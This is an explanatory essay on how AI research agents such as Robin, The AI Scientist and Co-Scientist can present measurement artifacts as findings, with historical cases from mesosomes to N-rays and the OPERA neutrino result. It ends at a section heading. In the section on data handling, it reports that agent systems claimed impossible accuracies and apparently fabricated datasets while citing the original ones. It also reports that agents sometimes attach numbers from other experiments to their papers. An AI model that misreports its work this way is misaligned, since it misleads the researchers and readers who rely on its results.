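# How automated research agents can mistake measurement artifacts for discoveries

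## What research agents do, and how a reading becomes a claim

A measurement artifact is a feature of the data that comes from the instrument, the sample handling or the analysis rather than the thing under study. Scientists have announced such artifacts as discoveries many times. Research agents are language models with software that lets them run code and use other tools. They now plan studies, analyse results and write papers in large numbers, and some have presented faults in their own equipment or code as findings.

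In 2026, 35 laboratories ran 936 research agents for twelve weeks and had them post their papers to a shared server. Most of the experiments trained or probed language models. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), a commentary on the study's preprint by Ahmad and colleagues, reports that agents at one point plotted thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement. An overloaded online service sends these errors when it refuses requests, so the curve showed that the service was busy.

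### From the instrument to the published claim

Several steps lie between a server's refusal and a claim about collapsing models, and a fault can enter at any of them. The steps are easier to see in a laboratory experiment. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang et al., 2025) is a useful example because it sets out who did what. It describes a system of language-model agents, also called Robin, from FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco. Given the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, the system searched the literature and proposed looking for drugs that make certain cells at the back of the eye swallow more debris.

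People did the measuring. They bathed cells in a drug for an hour, added beads that glow only in acid, and waited three hours. A cell that swallows a bead carries it into an acidic compartment, where the bead lights up. A flow cytometer then draws the cells past a laser one at a time and records the light from each. Robin had suggested fragments of real photoreceptors, but the team used beads because they were available, so the experiment differed from the plan before measurement began. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows for such differences in automated experiments by distinguishing the conditions that were commanded, the conditions that actually occurred, and what the instrument observed. It also notes that a change in signal may come from the specimen, from drift in the apparatus or from a measurement artifact. If a drug only made the compartment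 more acidic, the beads would glow brighter even though the cells had swallowed no more of them, and the brightness reading alone could not distinguish this from increased uptake.

The raw data are the file the instrument writes, which here holds at least 4,000 events for each well of cells. People and programs swap labels and lose readings, and the losses need not be random, since a drug that kills cells leaves fewer to count. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, a magazine article, describes a cruder fault that agents have added at this step. The computer scientist Nihar Shah and colleagues gave two agent systems a deliberately noisy dataset. One system reported accuracies of 95 and sometimes 100 percent, which the noise made impossible. Both systems seem at times to have made up a dataset, analysed it, and named the original in the write-up.

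Cleaning removes data that are not readings of the thing being studied. For a flow cytometer, this means drawing boundaries on a scatter plot to exclude debris, clumps and dead cells. Finch, Robin's data-analysis agent, drew them by running a clustering algorithm and choosing the cluster most likely to hold the main population of cells. That choice is a judgement, and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that human scientists draw the boundaries differently and may reach different conclusions as a result. Finch's results also varied between runs on identical data and instructions. For an experiment on a language model, the corresponding step can be one line of code that drops every request the service refused. If the script instead scores a missing answer as wrong, refusals lower the measured accuracy and cannot be distinguished from real failures in later steps.

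The analysis then reduces the cleaned data to a few numbers. Finch averaged the bead signal in each well and compared drug with plain solvent. For ripasudil, which Japan has approved for glaucoma, it found a 7.5-fold increase in swallowing. A human scientist's analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses found an increase, but they differ by a factor of about four, which is larger than many published effects. Ghareeb and colleagues mention one difference in method, which is that the human analyst also subtracted background light, using wells without beads. The background was very small, but even a large one would not explain the gap. If T is the brightness of the drug wells, C that of the control wells and B a background common to both, then (T − B)/(C − B) is greater than T/C whenever T > C > B > 0. Subtracting background should therefore have made the human figure higher than Finch's.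 The gap presumably comes from where each analyst drew the boundaries, or from what each chose to average.

Most readers will then see the result as the figure presents it. Members of the team reformatted Finch's plots for legibility, which is harmless, but choosing an axis label means interpreting the data. If the vertical axis is labeled "accuracy", a count of server errors looks like a model's performance.

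The next step is to explain the result. Robin proposed a follow-up on another drug, Y-27632, which acts on the same enzyme as ripasudil, and Finch found that the activity of one gene, ABCA1, had risen threefold in the treated cells. The gene makes a pump that moves fats out of cells, which fits an explanation based on clearing debris from the eye. The adjusted p-value was about 2 × 10⁻⁸³. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if chance alone were at work. A value that small rules out chance but not other causes. If somebody had handled the treated and untreated wells differently, that could have produced an equally small p-value. Ghareeb and colleagues leave open whether the change is specific to the drug or would follow from anything that makes cells take in more material.

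The original reading was the brightness of beads in a cultured cell line, but the abstract calls the result "a novel treatment" for a disease. Later work narrowed this gap somewhat. In a 2026 update to its original announcement, FutureHouse (2025) reports validation in primary human retinal cells. Nature Asia's press summary of the journal version still includes the researchers' caution that the treatments need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Readers who doubt a claim often cannot trace it back to the original reading. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83 percent had released code, but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

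### Language models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is a program that takes in text and estimates how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers train it to make these estimates using a very large body of writing. It can be very good at explaining data and writing code, but on its own it only turns text, and in many models images, into more text. It receives data from a server or a cytometer only when other software puts that data into its input.

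That other software is the scaffold. It passes the model's output to tools such as a code interpreter, a literature search or an instrument, feeds the results back, stores notes, and stops the process. A model inside such a loop is an agent. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) separates agents from assistants by the length and autonomy of their tasks. Ding and colleagues more precisely define a research agent as a system that performs at least one stage of research in which it, rather than a person, selects the next action.

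Albert is a deliberately simple example from ARIA, a British public agency that funds research. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) placed it in simulated worlds with invented natural laws and gave it three to six simulated instruments in each. The scaffold divides the work into roles, each a language model with its own instructions. An Explorer makes the first observations. A Theorist then proposes hypotheses and experiments to test them, a Director chooses an experiment, and a Technician carries it out. These three take turns until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

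A fifth role, the Chronicler, can make artifacts harder to detect. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the log of past experiments grows too long, the Chronicler summarizes the older part. Rowstron and Chadha list the loss of information in this step as one of the ways Albert can fail. If the summary of an experiment keeps the fall in accuracy but drops the error messages, the Theorist has to explain the fall without the evidence that it may be an artifact.

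### What three systems did, and what people did

Agents now perform every step from the raw file to the finished paper, usually with some human involvement. The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI and several universities, covers the most steps. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it proposes ideas in machine learning, discards those too close to published work, writes and runs the code, plots the results, writes the manuscript and reviews it. For a trial at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, people supplied the workshop's theme, picked the most promising outputs at each stage and chose three manuscripts to submit, but did not edit them. One received an average score of 6.33, above the usual acceptance threshold for the workshop, which accepted 70 percent of submissions. The team then withdrew it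 as planned.

Software did all the steps, but people chose those three manuscripts for review, partly by checking whether the code correctly implemented the idea. They had reason to check, since Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations among the system's common failures. The system's automatic filter checks less. It marks an experiment as buggy if the code stops with an error, or if a model that inspects the plots finds a problem such as a missing legend. Another model writes a critique of the code, which the system stores with the result. A script that silently counted refused requests as wrong answers could pass the filter, because it would run to the end and could produce a tidy plot.

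Google's Co-Scientist works at the opposite end of the process, before any reading is taken. In the version described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a scientist writes down a research goal, and agents that run on Google's Gemini model generate hypotheses, criticise them, rank them in a tournament and revise them. The scientist can add ideas or objections at any time. Laboratories then test the hypotheses. According to *XScientist* (2026), when the goal was to find existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, experts selected five of the proposed compounds, and three of them inhibited the cancer cells in preliminary tests. A high rank in the tournament means that language models judged a hypothesis favourably. The people who ran the cell experiments were responsible for checking them for artifacts.

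Robin did more of the data work than Co-Scientist but less of the experimental work than The AI Scientist. It chose the assay, proposed 30 drugs for the first round and interpreted the results. People selected the top five drugs, ran the assays and aligned the genetic sequences to the human genome before Finch received them. They also wrote the detailed instructions that, according to the team, Finch still depends on heavily.

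### Agents with and without a laboratory

Robin belongs with the agents that only analyse the data they receive, even though its data came fresh from a laboratory. *A Process-Centric Survey of AI for Scientific Discovery Through the EXHYTE Framework* contrasts Robin with Chemist-X, which runs chemical reactions under conditions generated by a language model and then measures the yield. If one of Robin's wells had looked odd, Finch could have reanalysed its data and Robin could have proposed another experiment, but only a person could have refilled the well. An agent connected to a laboratory could repeat a suspicious reaction, or run a sample containing no product to check whether the detector still reported some.

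Repeating the analysis does not remove errors in the data. Robin can launch ten Finch analyses of one dataset and take the consensus, which evens out differences between the agent's runs. But if a well was contaminated, all ten analyses start from the same contaminated numbers.

A system that can take new measurements may still be unable to tell an artifact from a discovery, because that depends on which measurement it takes. Xu and colleagues give the example of PIXL, an X-ray instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover, which identifies interesting spots as its data arrive and measures there for longer. A longer measurement averages away random noise, but if the detector were out of calibration, it would make the same wrong answer look more certain. New measurements also have drawbacks. Xu and colleagues treat diagnosis as an action that uses materials, carries risk and can damage the sample,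 and some samples allow only one attempt. Rowstron and Chadha built this trade-off into a second test, in which Albert had to find a good alloy of 40 ingredients from noisy readings. Every experiment after the fifteenth lowered the score, but so did submitting an alloy that had looked good only because of one lucky reading.

Agents that experiment on other programs can take new readings without a laboratory. The AI Scientist, for example, can run its code again, because the thing it studies is on the computer. The agents that plotted the rate-limit errors could have waited for the service to recover and sent the requests again, or counted how many of their failures were refusals. Either check would have taken very little work compared with writing a paper. When a research agent gets a surprising result, what evidence would show whether it comes from the world or from the instrument, the sample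 handling or the analysis? And which checks, replication practices and incentives would lead agents, and the people who run them, to collect that evidence before they publish?

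## Artifact, anomaly and phenomenon: how they differ

To measure the melting point of lead, a chemist heats a sample, reads a thermometer as the metal starts to melt, and repeats this many times. The readings scatter slightly, and perhaps none exactly equals the true value, which is a little over 327 degrees Celsius. *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) uses this example to distinguish data from phenomena. The thermometer readings are data, which people can observe directly. The melting point is a phenomenon, which they infer from the data and which a theory of metals should explain.

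Each reading depends on the purity of the sample, the gap between the sensor and the lead, the observer's attention and much else, so no theory of lead could predict the fourteenth reading. A phenomenon has fewer causes and recurs wherever they are present. Bogen and Woodward therefore expect it to be detectable by different procedures. One of their examples is the weak neutral current, a kind of interaction between subatomic particles that physicists detected in 1973. The evidence at CERN was about 100 of 290,000 photographs of particle tracks, while at an American laboratory it was 8 of about 330 records from electronic detectors. The same interaction accounted for both sets of data, although they looked nothing alike.

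An artifact, by contrast, does not come from the thing under study. According to Bogen and Woodward, scientists will suspect an artifact if an effect appears in only one very specialized body of data, or if its properties change greatly with the method of detection. This is only grounds for suspicion, because for years only one instrument may be able to detect a real effect.

An anomaly is an unexpected result that nobody can yet explain. It may turn out to be an artifact or a phenomenon, because "anomaly" describes what investigators know about a result, while the other two terms describe its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives an example from the physicist Giacomo Morpurgo's search for free quarks, particles with one or two thirds of an electron's charge. His apparatus at first gave a continuous spread of charges, which fitted neither whole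 nor fractional values. When he moved its plates further apart, he got only whole-number charges, which showed that the spread had been an artifact.

An artifact that matches expectations doesn't look like an anomaly, so nobody has a reason to investigate it. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the gyromagnetic ratio of the electron, which relates its magnetism to its rotation, and got 1, as their model of orbiting electrons predicted. They stopped looking for systematic errors. Other physicists repeated the measurement many times and settled on a value close to 2. Morpurgo also stopped adjusting his apparatus once it gave numbers he recognized, but he had better grounds because decades of experiments had supported whole-number charges, while Einstein and de Haas were relying on a model.

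### Fluctuations, fabrications and misattributed signals

A statistical fluctuation is a chance departure from the average. A fair coin can easily give seven heads in ten tosses, but another thousand tosses will bring the proportion close to half. Fluctuations still mislead people who look in many places. In the 1960s, particle physicists searched graphs for bumps, and they usually took a bump three standard deviations above the background as a sign of a new particle. Chance produces such a bump in a given interval of the graph only 0.27 percent of the time, but across 1,000 intervals it produces 2.7 false bumps on average. After someone pointed out how many graphs the field plotted each year, the physicists raised the requirement to four standard deviations, which chance reaches 0.0064 percent of the time.

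A fabricated number does not come from a measurement, whereas an artifact comes from a real instrument or script, so someone with the original files may be able to find the step that caused it. To detect a fabrication, a reader has to ask for the number's provenance, which is the record of the run, file and procedure that produced it. Checking provenance also catches genuine numbers that belong to a different experiment, a mistake agents sometimes make when writing papers.

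Scientists can also attribute a real signal to the wrong source, as astronomers did in 2014 when they mistook the glow of dust in our galaxy for a trace of the early universe. Their telescope had recorded a real pattern in the sky, so a second telescope of the same kind would have found it too.

### Why more data can make an artifact look more certain

The difference between an artifact and a fluctuation has a simple mathematical form. Write each reading as

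y = θ + b + ε

where θ is the true effect, b is the systematic error and ε is the noise. The systematic error is the same in every reading. The noise varies from one reading to the next, averages zero and has standard deviation σ. The average of n independent readings is θ + b plus the average noise, which has standard deviation σ/√n. Taking more readings shrinks the noise and leaves b as it was.

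Analysts often judge an effect by its z-score, the average divided by its standard error, σ/√n. If there is no effect (θ = 0) and the measurement bias b is one tenth of σ, too small to notice in any single reading, the expected z-score is b√n/σ, or 0.1√n.

| Readings (n) | Standard error | Expected z-score | p-value at that z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1σ | 1 | 0.32 |
| 900 | 0.033σ | 3 | 0.0027 |
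| 2,500 | 0.02σ | 5 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10,000 | 0.01σ | 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ |

With 100 readings, a careful analyst would usually report nothing. With 10,000 readings from the same instrument, and still no real effect, the average is about ten standard errors from zero. The estimate is still close to 0.1σ, but the 95 percent confidence interval is now roughly 0.08σ to 0.12σ, which excludes the true value of zero. A stricter threshold would not help much, because requiring four standard errors instead of three would only raise the number of readings needed to cross it from 900 to 1,600.

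Analysis of these readings alone cannot uncover the fault either, because θ and b enter them only as a sum. A perfect instrument measuring an effect of 0.1σ and a faulty instrument measuring nothing would produce the same distribution of readings. Telling them apart requires changing one term while holding the other fixed, either by using a different instrument, which changes b, or by testing where the effect cannot occur, which makes θ zero. Bogen and Woodward describe a test of the second kind from the 1920s, when physicists in Vienna counted faint flashes on a screen as evidence that carbon and other elements gave off protons. Rivals from Cambridge found that the Vienna observers kept reporting flashes when the supposed source was fully shielded.

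Research agents are especially prone to this problem when they experiment on software. Sending a language model another 10,000 prompts through the same script costs very little, but it makes the effect of any constant error in the script look more statistically significant.

### Mesosomes

In real experiments the systematic error can vary, and it may even depend on the thing under study. In the 1950s, for example, electron microscopes began to show pouches of folded membrane inside some bacteria. The Dutch microscopist Nanninga (2023) recounts in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’* that researchers called them peripheral bodies in 1953 and mesosomes in 1960. One of his senior colleagues took them for the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, which supply energy in more complex cells. Because the pouches often touched the cell's DNA, others proposed that they anchored it to the membrane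 and then split in two, which would help to separate the copies when the cell divided.

To get these images, microscopists fixed the cells with osmium tetroxide, a chemical that preserves their structure, and cut them into thin slices. Around 1967 Nanninga began using freeze-fracturing instead. He froze living cells, broke them open in a vacuum and made a metal replica of the broken surface. He concluded that *Bacillus subtilis* prepared in this way had no visible mesosomes. When he fixed the cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing and fracturing them, mesosomes appeared. Only the fixation step differed, so this is strong evidence that fixation produced the mesosomes. Conference audiences still reacted with disbelief and sometimes hostility, and in print he softened his conclusion to a recommendation of "some care".

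Philosophers have disagreed about what the mesosome episode means for the idea that a phenomenon should show up under different procedures. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen objected to this idea because, for 15 years, microscopists took images of specimens prepared by a variety of techniques as evidence that mesosomes existed. Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, replies that agreement between techniques could still have exposed the error. Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, doubts that such agreement is strong evidence and argues that microbiologists relied instead on the reliability of particular experimental processes.

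Nanninga's comparison suggests a way to keep Bogen and Woodward's criterion while answering Rasmussen. Two procedures should count as different only if they do not share the step that might be producing the effect. In the case of mesosomes, ten staining methods that all begin with osmium tetroxide would count as one procedure.

Even a structure that fixation creates can carry information about the living cell. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont of the Asian Citrus Psyllid* compares *B. subtilis* grown for 12 hours with and without diaphorin. Mesosome-like structures were frequent in the treated cells and inconspicuous in the untreated ones. If both groups went through the same fixation, the fixation alone cannot explain the difference. Diaphorin presumably altered the membrane so that it folded more readily when fixed, which in the formula would mean that b depended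 on the treatment. The images are fairly good evidence that diaphorin affects the membrane, even though they are poor evidence that living cells contain mesosomes. Whether a feature of the data is an artifact therefore depends on the claim it is used to support.

Microscopists have now also seen similar folds without chemical fixation. Afonso, Botting and colleagues (2026), in *Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans*, rapidly froze whole cells of a bacterium from drinking water and imaged them in three dimensions. About 35 percent of the cells had mesosome-like folds in the inner membrane. The team argued that the preparation had not caused the folds, partly because they appeared consistently in independent cultures of two strains. That makes a fluctuation very unlikely, but every sample went from agar into a salt solution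 and then into liquid ethane, and an artifact of that handling could have been just as consistent. Better arguments are that the cells were not chemically fixed and that other groups have seen comparable folds in frozen cells of other species. Still, *D. acidovorans* has a different kind of cell envelope from *B. subtilis*, so the finding does not overturn Nanninga's.

### Perytons

Perytons are also hard to classify, in their case because the instrument was working properly. A radio pulse from a distant source reaches Earth spread out in time, because thin plasma in space delays low frequencies more than high ones. Astronomers express the amount of plasma along the pulse's path as a dispersion measure, in parsecs per cubic centimeter. In 2007 a team reported a pulse with a dispersion measure of 375 in old data from the Parkes radio telescope in Australia. It was the first known fast radio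 burst, and it seemed to come from far outside our galaxy.

Other astronomers then found pulses in Parkes data with a similar sweep in frequency, many of them with dispersion measures near 400. They named these pulses perytons. A distant source would appear in only one or a few of the telescope's 13 beams, but a peryton appeared in all of them. Perytons also came mostly during office hours. *Fast Radio Bursts* (2018) lists atmospheric discharges, meteors and passing aircraft among the suggested causes. If something near the telescope could produce a pulse that looked like one from deep space, the original burst might also have come from nearby.

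Petroff, Keane and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope*, found the cause with the help of an interference monitor that the observatory installed in December 2014. The monitor covered a much wider range of frequencies than the telescope did. Parkes picked up three perytons in one week of January 2015, and each coincided with emission at 2.3 to 2.5 gigahertz, a range that includes the frequency of microwave ovens. An identical monitor 400 kilometers away recorded such emission during only one of them, probably by coincidence. A telescope in India observing the same field as Parkes during another peryton recorded nothing. The source therefore had to be at the Parkes site.

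The team needed three rounds of tests to identify the source. In February they heated mugs of water in the site's ovens and detected one peryton, which may have come from an oven someone else was using in another building. On March 12 they ran the ovens with the telescope pointing where perytons had been most common, and detected none. On March 17 they stopped the oven mid-cycle by opening its door. Three bright perytons appeared exactly when the door opened, with dispersion measures of about 410, 410 and 400. In further tests, opening the door produced a peryton roughly half the time. If the team had stopped after the second round, they might have wrongly ruled out the ovens.

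Whether a signal is an artifact or a phenomenon depends on what is being studied. The radio waves were real, and Petroff and colleagues produced them with two different ovens. An engineer studying ovens would therefore call the emission a phenomenon, but an astronomer studying the sky would call it an artifact because it came from equipment at the observatory.

Petroff and colleagues did not know what physical process makes an oven's signal sweep in frequency, or why the signal lasts a quarter of a second. They also could not reproduce a cluster of 16 perytons that Parkes had recorded within seven minutes in 1998. Bogen and Woodward's account implies that such gaps need not weaken the conclusion, since they hold that only phenomena require a systematic explanation. They were replying in part to a defense of parapsychology, which argued that telepathy would explain all the data at once, while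 critics explained it piecemeal by fraud, unconscious cues and chance. Bogen and Woodward answer that the critics only have to show that the experiments failed to rule out these other causes, because telepathy has nothing to explain until reliable experiments establish it.

Petroff and colleagues compared the original fast radio burst with perytons and concluded that it was probably genuine. It had been bright in only three beams. The telescope's dish had blocked the line of sight to the oven whose perytons had a similar dispersion measure. The other oven was in the visitors' center, which was closed when the burst arrived at 5:50 in the morning. Dismissing the burst because it looked like a peryton would probably have meant missing a discovery.

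### Treating a phenomenon as a fault

In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, radio astronomers at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, were preparing a large horn-shaped antenna for measurements of our galaxy. Radio astronomers express noise as a temperature, and after allowing for the atmosphere, the ground and the antenna, they measured about 3.5 degrees more than they expected. They treated the excess as a fault. They compared the antenna with a reference source cooled with liquid helium, taped over its seams, and removed a pair of pigeons and their droppings. The noise hardly changed. It was also the same in every direction and every season, which ruled out New York City, the Sun and the Milky Way as the source.

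A fault inside the antenna would also have produced the same excess in every direction. Penzias and Wilson could not compare the signal with an empty patch of sky, because it filled the whole sky. Robert Dicke's group at Princeton had predicted that a hot early universe should have left faint microwave radiation everywhere, and was building a receiver to look for it. The two groups published companion papers in 1965, and other instruments soon detected radiation of about the same temperature at other wavelengths. Together, the prediction and these measurements established that the excess noise was the cosmic microwave background, which became some of the best evidence for the Big Bang.

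Edward Ohm, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, had found an excess of about three degrees with the same antenna in 1961. It lay within his margin of error, and he did not pursue it. Penzias and Wilson had measured their equipment's contributions more precisely, so they could not attribute the excess to uncertainty about b, though they were no more willing than Ohm to believe in a discovery. A research agent that dismissed every unexplained excess as a fault would report fewer artifacts as discoveries, but it would also miss real phenomena such as the cosmic microwave background.

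### Franklin's reasons for trusting a result

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, has collected the strategies that experimenters use to argue that a result is not an artifact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his list together with two strategies from the philosopher Ian Hacking, which come first here:

- Intervene on the object and check that the reading changes as predicted. A cell should change shape under the microscope when someone injects fluid into it.
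- Confirm the result with a different kind of instrument. Optical and electron microscopes have different faults, so they are unlikely to produce the same false pattern of dots.
- Calibrate the apparatus on something familiar. A new spectrometer should reproduce the known spectrum of hydrogen.
- Check that expected artifacts appear. If a sample has to be in oil, the spectrum of the oil should show up in the data.
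- Eliminate plausible errors and alternative explanations. Scientists who reported electric discharges in Saturn's rings first ruled out faulty data transmission, lightning and dust.
- Argue from the pattern in the results. Galileo's crude telescope might have created spots of light near Jupiter, but hardly spots that moved like a small planetary system.
- Explain the results with an independently supported theory. Two experiments measured the mass of the W particle at about 81 and 80 units, and theory had predicted 82.
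- Use an apparatus that itself rests on a well-supported theory, such as a radio telescope.
- Use statistics to show that chance is an unlikely explanation.

Franklin does not regard these strategies as rules, and no combination of them guarantees a correct result. For example, the electron microscope rests on a well-supported theory of how electrons form an image, but that theory doesn't cover the chemical preparation of the specimen, which produced mesosomes. Statistical arguments deal with the noise, ε. Most of the other strategies help to estimate b or show that b alone is unlikely to have produced the result.

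### The experimenter's regress

Calibration needs a familiar signal, and the sociologist Harry Collins argues that at the frontier of research there may not be one. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2016), he traces the argument to a paper he wrote in 1975, after fieldwork among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. Einstein's general relativity predicts these ripples in space and time. Joseph Weber, of the University of Maryland, had reported detecting them with large metal bars that should vibrate very slightly as a wave passed, but six other experiments found nothing.

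A good detector gives the correct result. If strong enough waves were reaching Earth, the correct result was a detection, and Weber had the good detector. If they were not, his critics did. But physicists needed a good detector to find out whether the waves were there, and they couldn't tell which detector was good without knowing whether the waves were there. Collins calls this circle the experimenter's regress. This problem does not always arise. Collins also studied a physicist who struggled to build a type of powerful laser, and everyone agreed that the test was whether the laser could vaporize concrete.

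Weber's critics calibrated their detectors by sending pulses of known energy into the bars and checking that the detectors registered them. Collins denies that such a substitute signal gives an independent reason to trust a detector. The pulse is a useful test only if the bar responds to it as it would to a gravitational wave, and nobody had a confirmed wave for comparison. In notes hosted by Cardiff University, Collins says Weber could have defended his case for longer by rejecting the calibration. He concludes that negotiation among the scientists ended the dispute, and that their careers and interests played a part. He gives particular weight to one critic, whose rhetoric encouraged the others to blame Weber's experiment rather than their own.

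Franklin replies that the physicists had good reasons for their verdict. The critics exchanged data and programs and confirmed one another's results. To check whether their own method of analysis had missed Weber's signals, they applied his preferred method to their data and still found nothing. That method also failed to pick up the calibration pulses. Weber admitted that a programming error had created false coincidences between his two detectors. He had also reported coincidences between two detectors whose recordings were made four hours apart. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin adds that the case is not at all typical, because in most experiments the suitability of the calibration signal is not in serious doubt.

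Franklin and Collins have since moved closer together. In *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* (2016), they agree that the acceptance of scientific results is partly social, but they still disagree about historical method and about what particular scientists intended. Collins notes that other practitioners criticized all but one of the six attempts to replicate Weber's experiment.

The coincidences four hours apart are the strongest part of Franklin's case because they avoid the regress. A gravitational wave crosses the Earth in a fraction of a second, so no single wave could have produced them. Physicists could therefore see that Weber's procedure generated false signals, without first agreeing on whether detectable waves existed or whose detector was better. To show that the critics' detectors were sensitive enough to find a wave, they still needed the calibration that Collins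 questions. A research agent that measures a new property of language models may be in Weber's position, with no model that everyone agrees has the property. It can still run its procedure on a system that cannot have the property, such as a program that answers at random, and check whether the procedure produces an apparent discovery.

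## Three artifacts announced by physicists, and how they were caught

Physicists took about eighteen months to discard N-rays, a supposed form of radiation that a French laboratory announced in 1903. They took less than a year each to correct two far more elaborate mistakes: a 2011 measurement in which neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, and a 2014 observation in which a telescope at the South Pole seemed to have found a trace of gravitational waves from the birth of the universe. All three teams had checked their results before announcing them, but none of their checks could have detected the error.

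### N-rays, 1903 to 1904

Prosper-René Blondlot, a physicist at the University of Nancy, was testing whether X-rays can be polarized, as light can. He put a small electric spark in the path of the rays and watched for changes in its brightness. He saw changes, but a quartz prism bent whatever was causing them, and it did not bend X-rays. Blondlot concluded that he had found a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after Nancy.

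He and others soon used spots of faintly glowing paint as well as sparks. An observer sat in a dark room, watched the spot and reported when it brightened. They used no meter, so each reading was the observer's judgement of a barely visible change.

Another new radiation seemed plausible at the time. Physicists had discovered X-rays in 1895 and radioactivity in 1896, and Blondlot was a respected experimenter whose work on the speed of electromagnetic waves Henri Poincaré had praised. About 120 scientists reported N-rays in some 300 papers. They said the rays came from most substances, including the human body, but not from green wood or certain treated metals.

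Blondlot, too, had evidence that looked independent. He photographed the spark with and without the rays, and the photographs differed. He spread the rays into a spectrum with an aluminum prism, measured their wavelengths with diffraction gratings, and confirmed them by a second optical method. But both methods required an observer to watch a glowing surface brighten and fade. Because they shared this suspect step, they count as one procedure, as in the mesosome case.

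Lord Kelvin, William Crookes and Heinrich Rubens all looked for N-rays and failed to find them. Otto Lummer, a German physicist who also failed, suggested that the effect came from the observer's eye. In very dim light the edge of the retina is more sensitive than its center, so a faint spot can seem to brighten when the observer looks slightly to one side. These failures did not settle the dispute. In an early case of the experimenter's regress, believers could reply that seeing N-rays took practice and sensitive eyes.

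Robert Wood, an American physicist who had spent a morning trying and failing to see N-rays, visited the laboratory in 1904 and described the visit in a letter to *Nature* on 29 September. He asked the observers to say, from the brightness of a screen, when his hand was blocking the rays. They never got it right, and they reported changes while his hand was still. They then showed him the spectrum. The slit that let the rays through was 2 or 3 millimeters wide, but they claimed to see details less than a tenth of a millimeter apart, and told him this was one of the rays' astonishing properties.

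Wood removed the prism in the dark. Without it the rays should have gone straight on, but the observers still found bright and dark spots in the same places. He also asked them to tell from the glowing screen which way round he had placed the prism, and they were wrong in all three trials, which they blamed on fatigue. In another demonstration, a steel file was supposed to give off rays that sharpened an observer's sight. Wood swapped the file for a piece of wood of the same shape, and the observer noticed no difference.

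Wood showed that the observers' reports did not depend on whether the prism or the file was there, so he did not have to decide whose eyes were good enough. Removing the supposed source is a negative control, like shielding the source in the Vienna experiments of the 1920s. Wood also had to do this secretly, because the artifact came from what the observers expected to see. If they had watched him remove the prism, they would probably have stopped seeing the spectrum.

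The photographs were harder to dismiss, because an observer's expectations can't change how a photographic plate responds to light. But Wood pointed out that the operator moved the plate by hand between exposures with and without the rays. An operator who knew which exposure was which could unintentionally favor one of them slightly, and many small differences would add up on the plate.

Wood's visit took about three hours. By 1905 hardly anyone outside Nancy believed in N-rays. A French magazine proposed a further test, in which Blondlot would have to identify which sealed boxes contained a source. He declined in 1906 because he considered the phenomena too delicate, and he reportedly still believed in them twenty years later.

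### Langmuir's symptoms

Irving Langmuir, an American chemist who had won the Nobel Prize, discussed N-rays in a 1953 talk on what he called "pathological science". He meant research in which honest scientists deceive themselves through wishful thinking and effects at the threshold of perception. He listed six symptoms:

- A barely detectable cause produces the effect, and making the cause stronger makes little difference.
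- The effect stays close to the limit of detection, or takes very many measurements to establish.
- The scientists claim great accuracy.
- They propose fantastic theories that are contrary to experience.
- They answer criticism with excuses made up on the spot.
- The ratio of supporters to critics rises, then gradually falls to almost nothing.

N-rays show most of these symptoms. Observers had to make the spot barely visible before they could see it brighten, they claimed to resolve details far finer than the slit allowed, and they explained failed trials by fatigue or poor eyesight. Support grew quickly and then collapsed. The first symptom fits at least in part, since a steel file or a human hand was supposed to be a strong enough source. The fourth fits least well, because a new radiation was not a fantastic idea in 1903, though it was odd that nearly everything except green wood was supposed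 to emit it.

Later writers have applied the label to other cases, such as polywater, a supposed new form of water. The list is better for describing such episodes than for detecting them early, because real effects, such as the weak neutral current, can also be faint and take many measurements to establish, and nobody can observe the last symptom until the claim has failed.

### OPERA, 2011 to 2012

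OPERA was a large detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Physicists built it to observe neutrinos changing from one type into another. Neutrinos are very light particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, and these came in a beam from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, 730 kilometers away. Since the team knew where and when the beam started, it could also measure the neutrinos' speed.

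Light would cover the distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, September 2011) reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than that, which would put them about 18 meters ahead of light. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds and the systematic uncertainty 7.4. The combined uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, so the result was six standard deviations from the speed of light.

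OPERA's result conflicted with relativity, which does not allow neutrinos to travel faster than light, and with earlier evidence. In 1987 detectors on Earth caught neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light-years away. At the excess speed OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years before the star's light, but they arrived within hours of it. However, OPERA's neutrinos had more than a thousand times as much energy, so both measurements could have been right, though this was unlikely.

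#### The timing chain

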